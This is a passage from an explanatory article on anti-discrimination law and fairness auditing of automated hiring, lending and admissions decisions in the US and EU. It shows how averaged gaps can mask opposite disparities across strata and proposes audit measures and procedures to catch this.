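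The company objected that plaintiffs could gerrymander the age groups until one of them showed a significant gap, which is the problem of searching through subgroups. The court replied that judges can exclude unreliable evidence, and that an expert can check whether the result holds for several age limits or use a model that treats age as continuous. It also approved of allowing only groups with a lower limit, such as "50 and over", which rules out a hand-picked band such as 50 to 55. It sent back to the trial court the question of whether the plaintiffs' expert could be relied on after failing to use a procedure that reduces false positives.

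*Karlo* binds federal courts only in the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and it conflicts with decisions in three other circuits. The Eighth Circuit had worried that employers would need to achieve parity among an almost infinite number of age groups. The Third Circuit also based its reasoning on the nature of age, saying that leaving some black candidates out of the comparison in *Teal* would have made it unclear whether race was the reason for the gap. A plaintiff who wants to compare only black and white applicants to one department therefore can't assume that the same rule applies.

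### Correcting a total

US law restricts when an employer can adjust its decisions to equalize totals between groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city had thrown out the results of promotion exams because of their effect on minority candidates. The Supreme Court held that an employer making such a race-based decision needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large statistical gap isn't enough by itself, because the exam might be job-related.

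Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust results by using different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate cut-offs worked better than parity training in the experiments by Lipton and colleagues, but they are clearly disparate treatment. A developer who trains a model for raw parity to avoid a disparate impact claim can therefore create a disparate treatment claim.

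### The four-fifths rule

Regulators needed a simpler test than a trial, so in 1978 four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. Connecticut's written test failed this rule with a ratio of 54.17 / 79.54, or 68%, but its final promotions passed easily.

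Applied to the two-department example, the rule gives the wrong signal twice:

| Policy | Group 0 selected | Group 1 selected | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 3 of 100 | 27 of 200 | 22% | Fails |
| Masked policy | 10 of 100 | 20 of 200 | 100% | Passes |

The rule flags the policy that treats comparable people alike and clears the one that does not. An employer whose policy is flagged could still defend it by showing that its criteria were job-related. The passing result is more troubling, because a regulator may not investigate any further.

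Under the same guidelines, the agencies would not usually take enforcement action over one component of a selection process if the overall result, or bottom line, showed no adverse impact. They described this as a choice about how to use their resources. The Court noted in *Teal* that the agencies had said the bottom line "is not a rule of law" and that a rejected candidate could still sue. A company that designs its audits around the four-fifths rule is therefore preparing for a regulator's initial review, not for a lawsuit.

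### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires employers to publish the ratio if they use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. For each category of people, the auditor divides the selection rate by that of the most selected category. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the category that scored above the median.

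The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and the combinations of the two. Including the combinations improves on the older practice. Kearns and colleagues imagine a system that approves only black men and white women. An auditor who followed the city's rules would catch it, because the ratios for black women and white men would be zero.

However, the rules don't require the auditor to compare candidates for the same job or with the same qualifications. An employer could pool its departments, which would give the two-department mask a ratio of 1.00 for both groups. Pooling could also make a fair employer look biased. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

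Few employers seem to have published audit reports. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found 18 reports. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Because most employers publish no test results, a stricter statistical test would have made little difference.

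### Europe's more flexible comparison

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

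The EU's Court of Justice also refused to let advantages offset disadvantages in *Barber* (1990), where it held that employers must give men and women equal pay in each element of their remuneration, not just in the package as a whole. One reason was that judges would find it hard to check an overall assessment of many different benefits. The case concerned parts of one person's pay, so it doesn't directly address a policy that harms some women and helps others, but the court showed the same distrust of totals.

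European law has no four-fifths rule, and national courts decide in each case what difference is significant. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British law that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, so the women's rate was 89% of the men's. The Court thought this difference didn't appear large enough on its face, but said a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time.

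*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* defends this flexibility. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that judges choose the comparison group, the relevant disadvantage and the acceptable justification according to context, and that no metric can make those choices for them. They worry that automated discrimination may be too subtle to notice without statistics, so they propose that companies routinely report conditional demographic disparity. This measure compares a protected group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted among people who are alike in chosen respects. Courts would use the figures as evidence but still decide whether the disparity was unlawful.

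The proposal suits European law well because it separates measurement from judgment and makes the choice of strata visible. How well it detects masking depends on how a company reports the results. Opposite gaps in different departments would cancel out in a single weighted average, which is what Amazon's software produced, so the company would need to report separate figures for each department to reveal them. The company would also choose the strata initially, so a court would need enough information to try others.

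The EU's AI Act doesn't settle on a metric either. It sets no threshold for selection rates and doesn't require comparing people within strata. Providers of high-risk systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring and university admissions, must examine their training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. This helps with the conditional test, which requires knowing who belongs to which group.

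These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the uses just mentioned. European employers and lenders must already obey the ordinary law on direct and indirect discrimination, which covers decisions by software as well as by people.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US federal government has moved away from claims based on totals. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and to review the regulations that support them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, then decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025.

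Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims in court without the commission's help. But they lose an investigator who can demand an employer's records, which matters a great deal when the evidence is statistical.

The change goes further for organisations that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids them to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. Private plaintiffs have been unable to sue for disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so they relied on federal agencies to enforce regulations against it. In December 2025, the Department of Justice repealed its own disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. An unequal total with no evidence of intent no longer violates the department's rules for the programmes it funds.

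Lending rules have moved in the same direction. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed interpreting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as not making lenders liable for disparate impact. Lenders would still break the law if they intentionally used a neutral-looking feature as a proxy for race or sex. Under that reading, a gap in overall approval rates would matter little legally, and the useful evidence would be how a lender treats applicants with similar incomes and credit histories.

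These changes make raw parity a less important target for American companies and comparisons between similar people a more important one. They could also weaken the conditional test in practice, because disparate-impact law forces employers to justify a diploma requirement or a written test. Without it, a company can stratify by an irrelevant requirement without officials demanding an explanation.

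### Colorado's new law

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have been the first broad state law to require care against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Scace (2026) writes in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the old law required users of AI systems to take various steps to prevent discrimination, while the new one mainly concerns notice.

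The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and education. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), organisations must tell people that they use such a tool and, after an unfavourable decision, explain in plain language what role it played. People can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data, but they can't demand a correction to a score or a prediction.

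None of this requires a parity test. A woman rejected by the two-department employer would learn that a model had influenced the decision, and she could check whether it had her work history right. But even a complete and accurate explanation of her rejection would not reveal that the same model had hired half of the men who applied to her department.

Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new act affects it only in minor ways. Shortly before the act passed, the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) reported that the bill creates no new grounds for private lawsuits but clarifies how fault is assigned in existing discrimination cases. That could matter when an employer and a model's developer blame each other, for instance over who asked for a zero average.

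Colorado's attorney general was still writing the detailed rules in the autumn. The interim draft of 6 October kept the January start date, and the accompanying letter promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise doesn't bind the state and gives businesses nothing definite to plan for. The emphasis on intent is the greater concern for anyone worried about masking, because an optimiser can produce a masked policy that nobody intended.

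California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and come slightly closer to requiring a test. Businesses must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer. Zweifel-Keegan explains that an employer is exempt if it uses a hiring tool solely to assess how well candidates would perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. An employer that wants the exemption needs some evidence that the tool doesn't unlawfully discriminate, and a balanced total would be weak evidence under *Teal* and *Bostock*.

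## How should automated decisions be audited?

New York City's audit rules, the EU's AI Act and Colorado's new law don't require auditors to compare groups within strata, so an auditor who wants to catch a masked policy has to design that comparison. The auditor must decide whether to examine the model or its recorded decisions, how to summarise the gaps across many strata without letting them cancel out, and which choices to settle before looking at any results.

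### Auditing the model as well as its decisions

Yang and colleagues argue that regulators should constrain the decision rule instead of relying on statistics about past decisions. They accept that the averaged gap is useful for detecting unequal treatment when a firm makes no effort to hide it, but masking makes it a poor requirement. They recommend standards for the model such as counterfactual fairness, which requires that each person get the same decision they would have got as a member of the other group.

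The best reason for an auditor to want access to the model is sample size. Berkeley's department B had 25 female applicants in 1973, so the gap between its admission rates for women and men had a standard error of about ten percentage points. An auditor who can run the model can test it on, say, 10,000 reference cases from each group in a stratum, such as past applications. The auditor can then calculate a(x,1) and a(x,0) directly, and the standard error of the gap is at most 0.7 points. The auditor can also do this before the model is used to make decisions.

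The reference cases have to resemble the people the model will be used to assess, because a selection rate is specific to the population it is measured on. If places are limited, the auditor also has to run the model on whole pools of applicants, since each person's chance of selection depends on who else applies.

An auditor has to compare real people from each group, with all their other features, within each stratum. Changing only the recorded group on an application and seeing whether the decision changes is not enough. In the two-department university, that test would expose the original masked policy, because relabelling a group-1 applicant to the large department as group 0 raises the chance of admission from zero to 50%. But it would miss the version that relies on postcodes, because that model never receives the group as an input. Real members of the two groups still face gaps of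 −27 and +55 points in the two departments under that version.

None of this requires access to the model's internal workings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used synthetic data to train 1,650 small classifiers whose raw parity gaps varied widely. They then trained neural networks as auditors to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. Some auditors received only the classifier's predictions, while others also received its raw scores or hidden layers. The number of queries and the size of the auditing network affected the results more than the level of access did. Access mattered more in a separate task, detecting manipulated responses.

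The classifiers had only five inputs, and raw parity is easier to estimate than parity within strata. Still, an audit of many strata probably depends even more on data, since each stratum needs its own cases. Companies often resist giving access because of trade secrets, so for a fairness audit, a regulator could reasonably accept less access in return for more queries.

A rule for the model also doesn't settle which strata to use. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that when the model may use the protected attribute and the causal relationships are uncertain, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity within levels of ability, which still requires someone to decide what counts as ability.

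A model audit doesn't cover what people do with the output either. If admissions officers overrule the model more often for one group, only the final decisions will show it. Yang and colleagues themselves call statistical tests essential when the decision mechanism is unknown, as it usually is with human decisions and proprietary models. An auditor who knows the strata may also need only a few dozen recorded decisions to expose a large mask. Regulators should therefore ask for both the records and the ability to run the model.

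### Measures that cannot cancel

Gaps can't cancel in a summary that ignores their signs. The simplest summary of this kind is the largest gap in any stratum, whichever group it favours. Another is the average absolute gap:

Σₓ Pr(x) × |a(x,1) − a(x,0)|

For the masked policy in the two-department example, the largest gap is 100 points, and the average absolute gap is 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 100, or about 67 points. The table compares three policies for that university. All figures are in percentage points, and signed gaps are group 1 minus group 0.

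| Policy | Raw gap | Averaged gap | Average absolute gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | +10.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked, using the group | 0 | 0 | 67 | 100 |
| Masked, using postcodes | −2.4 | 0 | 36 | 55 |

Only the last two columns separate equal treatment from masking.

Ghassemi and colleagues place both measures in one family. They calculate a distance d(x) between the groups in each stratum, give each stratum a weight q(x), and combine the distances:

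[Σₓ q(x) × d(x)^p]^(1/p)

Here p is a number the auditor chooses, not the protected attribute. With p = 1, the result is a weighted average of the distances. Larger values of p give more influence to the worst strata, and as p grows without limit the result approaches the largest distance.

For yes-or-no decisions, d(x) can be the absolute gap in selection rates. For scores, Ghassemi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. It can detect differences that a comparison of average scores would miss. Suppose every woman in a stratum scores 50, while half of the men score 30 and half score 70. The average is 50 for both sexes, but the Wasserstein distance is 20, and an employer with a cut-off of 60 would hire half of the men and none of the women.

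An auditor should report both the average and the largest gap across strata. An average absolute gap of five points could mean a five-point gap in every stratum. It could also mean that, in a stratum containing 5% of the people, everyone in one group is rejected and everyone in the other is accepted, with no gap elsewhere.

The average absolute gap still depends on how the income bands are weighted. Ghassemi and colleagues describe a lender with ten times as many female as male applicants, where most of the women have high incomes and most of the men have low ones. Suppose that 1,000 women and 100 men apply, with 80% of the women in the high band and 80% of the men in the low band. The lender treats the sexes alike in the high band, but in the low band its approval rate is 40 percentage points higher for women than for men. If each band is weighted by its share of all applicants, the average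 gap is about ten points, although four fifths of the men face a 40-point disadvantage. If each band's weight is the average of its shares among women and among men, the average gap is 20 points. Both weightings understate the disadvantage for men, but neither can reduce the measured gap to zero.

An engineer can also use these measures as constraints. To keep a gap's absolute value below a limit, the engineer requires both the gap and its negative to be below it. Both conditions are linear, so standard software can still solve the problem. Averaged parity needs only one linear equation, but that is a weak reason to prefer it in an optimiser, at least when there are few enough strata to estimate the gap in each.

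Sampling noise inflates absolute gaps, which is their main drawback. Signed errors tend to cancel out, but absolute gaps can't because they are never negative. Suppose a fair employer selects half of all applicants in ten strata, each with 20 people from each group. By chance alone, the average absolute gap will be about 12.5 percentage points, and the largest will typically be about 30. With 200 people from each group in each stratum, the average falls to about four points.

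In the six Berkeley departments, the average absolute gap is 6.4 points, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 3.5 points even if every department treated the sexes alike. Without department A, the average is 2.8 points, slightly less than the 3.3 expected by chance. An auditor who published the 6.4-point gap without this comparison would make Berkeley look much worse than the evidence justifies.

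*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that existing software for summarising gaps between groups has this flaw. The error is largest when some groups are small, and dividing people by race and ten-year age band can leave many groups with a single member. Leaving out such groups reduces the noise but excludes people who may already be marginalised. The paper instead offers a corrected estimator. It also cautions that bootstrapping, a common way to measure uncertainty by resampling the data, adds variability that a simple correction doesn't remove.

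### Training for parity within strata

Using only the legitimate features guarantees parity within strata, but Ghassemi and colleagues found that it made predictions much less accurate. They trained models on US census records to predict high incomes, with sex as the protected attribute and occupation as the stratum. They measured accuracy by how often a model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, where guessing scores 50%. A model given many features scored 83%, and one given only the occupation scored 55%.

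Their two methods, FairLeap and FairBiT, keep the other features and add a penalty for unequal treatment during training:

average prediction error + λ × disparity within strata

Raising λ makes the model fairer but usually less accurate. FairLeap's penalty is a weighted average of the distances between the groups within each stratum. FairBiT compares the groups' joint distributions of stratum and score, and adds a penalty for matching people in different strata.

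On the census data, FairBiT's strongest penalty reduced the average distance within occupations by 46% compared with its weakest, while accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On a survey of drug use, with education as the stratum, it reduced the distance by 94%, and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. FairLeap also achieved a 46% reduction on the census data, with accuracy of about 78%. Stronger FairLeap penalties removed almost all of the disparity, but accuracy fell to about 55%, no better than using occupation alone. Partial improvement therefore required little loss of accuracy, but the loss required for near-complete parity depended heavily on the data. Neither method generally reduced the raw gap much, as expected when the groups are distributed differently across strata.

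FairBiT is also slower. Ghassemi and colleagues needed about two hours to train one model with FairBiT on records of 21,000 law students, and less than ten minutes with FairLeap. They attribute FairBiT's slowness to unoptimised code.

FairBiT has a conceptual problem that is harder to fix. The paper states that a large enough charge keeps all of FairBiT's matching within strata, but this is possible only if both groups have the same distribution over the strata. In the paper's own loan table, 60% of the women and 10% of the men are in the high-income band, so any complete matching has to pair some high-income women with men who earn less. FairBiT therefore penalizes a bank for those pairs if it approves richer applicants more often, even if it treats men and women with equal incomes alike. FairLeap compares people only within strata, so it fits the conditional criterion better.

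Both methods use the protected attribute in training but don't need it when the model makes decisions. A separate team can calculate the penalty, so the developers never have to see anyone's race or sex. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that this suits financial firms, which often keep such data away from the people who build models.

Cui, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Optimal Individualized Decision Rules with Conditional Demographic Parity*, use separate cut-offs instead. Their method estimates how much each person would benefit from a favourable decision, then selects people whose benefit exceeds a cut-off for their group and stratum:

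Group 1: w(x) / Pr(1 | x)

Group 0: −w(x) / Pr(0 | x)

For each stratum, a simple search adjusts one number, w(x), until the groups' selection rates match. A positive w(x) makes the rule stricter for group 1 and more lenient for group 0, with the larger change for whichever group is smaller in that stratum. If the gap is already within a tolerance the policymaker allows, w(x) is zero and the rule stays the same.

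They tested the method on 7,135 people from an experiment in Oregon, where the state had used a lottery to offer public health insurance to low-income adults. The rule chose whom to insure to reduce medical debt. The protected attribute was whether a person had provided materials in English, and the strata were three income bands. When the tolerance fell from 30 points to zero, the average absolute gap fell from 29 points to about seven, and the estimated benefit fell by only 0.5%. Some of the remaining seven points may be noise, since the test sets had only about 1,400 people. The benefit fell more in one of their simulations, by about a third, when the tolerance was tightened from 25 points to zero.

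More data in large strata can't compensate for a shortage in small ones. Cui and colleagues' error bounds include a term that shrinks only with the square root of the number of people in the smallest stratum. To halve that term, a developer needs four times as many people in that stratum.

The rule also uses the protected attribute openly, which may count as disparate treatment in the United States. Changing only someone's recorded group could change the decision, even though both groups have equal selection rates in every stratum. An audit that changes only this input can therefore flag a rule that passes the conditional test, and it can also miss a rule that fails the test by using a proxy. The advantage of using the attribute openly is that the rule preserves the order of candidates within each group and stratum, as did the separate cut-offs that Lipton and colleagues tested.

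A developer who can't retrain a vendor's model can adjust its scores afterwards. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* gives a way to do this for numerical predictions, using the protected attribute as well as the scores. The method's guaranteed limits on unfairness and lost accuracy shrink with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving them takes eight times as much data. The paper proves that, in general, no method can improve substantially on that rate.

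### An order of work

An audit should start with a written statement of what the decision is for and who is supposed to benefit. Parity can harm both groups, as in the diabetes example, and an auditor who doesn't know the decision's purpose can't tell when it does. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would go further and judge a policy mainly by its consequences. That works well when everyone agrees on the benefit, as with a medical test, but less well for university places, where people disagree about what admissions should achieve.

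The auditor should then justify the strata and fix them before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose strata that give a convenient answer. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) emphasises that the formula for conditional parity can't justify the choice of conditioning variables, so the reasons must come from outside it, such as from law or knowledge of the field.

Wachter and colleagues would resist a fixed list of strata, because European judges choose the comparison to suit the case. Jung and colleagues would replace most strata with estimated risk where reliable outcome data exist. An auditor can accommodate both by fixing a main set of strata for the verdict and publishing counts detailed enough for others to regroup the data, as far as privacy allows. Any regrouping proposed after the results are known should prompt further investigation but not decide the verdict.

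The audit report should give the raw gap, the averaged gap, the gap in every stratum, the average absolute gap and the largest gap. A large raw gap with no gaps inside the strata points to how people came to be in those strata, which may call for a change in recruitment or in the requirements. An averaged gap far from zero suggests that one group is generally favoured among comparable people. An averaged gap near zero with large gaps inside the strata is a sign of masking, where gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If a regulator needs a single figure to compare firms, the average absolute gap, corrected for noise, is safer than the averaged gap.

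Recalculating the averages with several sets of weights shows whether the result depends on one arbitrary choice. The auditor should publish these sets in advance, for the same reason as the strata. Ghassemi and colleagues let users choose the weights according to their values, which is reasonable for research but gives a company under audit too much freedom.

Small strata need confidence intervals, and the auditor needs a third verdict besides pass and fail. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed an audit that queries a model one case at a time. After each answer, it compares how well the data fit a gap within the permitted tolerance with how well they fit a larger gap. It stops when the evidence clearly favours one or the budget runs out.

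Audits were often inconclusive when a model's gap was close to the tolerance, because such gaps take far more data to judge. By a rough calculation, if about half of all people are selected and the tolerance is five points, an ordinary test needs fewer than 300 cases to show that a 20-point gap is too large, but about 60,000 for a six-point gap. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes reduced the number of queries, but helped little near the tolerance. Equal opportunity also took more data than raw parity, because only people with the favourable true outcome count towards it. A comparison within one stratum has the same disadvantage.

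Confidence intervals don't account for errors in the protected attribute. Many lenders don't record race, so auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines the resulting error and proposes a bound on its size. The error depends largely on whether, among people with the same estimated probability of belonging to a group, decisions still vary with actual membership.

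An auditor who has to guess applicants' groups can understate or overstate the gaps, as the two masked policies show. Suppose the auditor guesses from postcodes and is right 90% of the time. If the university uses the true group, the measured gaps shrink from −50 and +100 points to about −24 and +67. If the university uses the postcode itself, they grow from −27 and +55 to about −34 and +68. The auditor should therefore report a range that allows for both kinds of error.

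The last step is to repeat the audit after deployment, using real decisions, because applicants change, developers update models, and staff learn when to overrule the models. The deployed model can also differ from the certified one. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) and *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) study how far audits can limit this difference.

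Repeated audits also need a correction for repeated testing. The stopping rule that Pitsiorlas and colleagues use is a practical starting point, but they don't claim exact guarantees for its error rates. A regulator who intends to impose penalties should first check the false-alarm rate by simulating fair systems with the same strata, group sizes and audit schedule.
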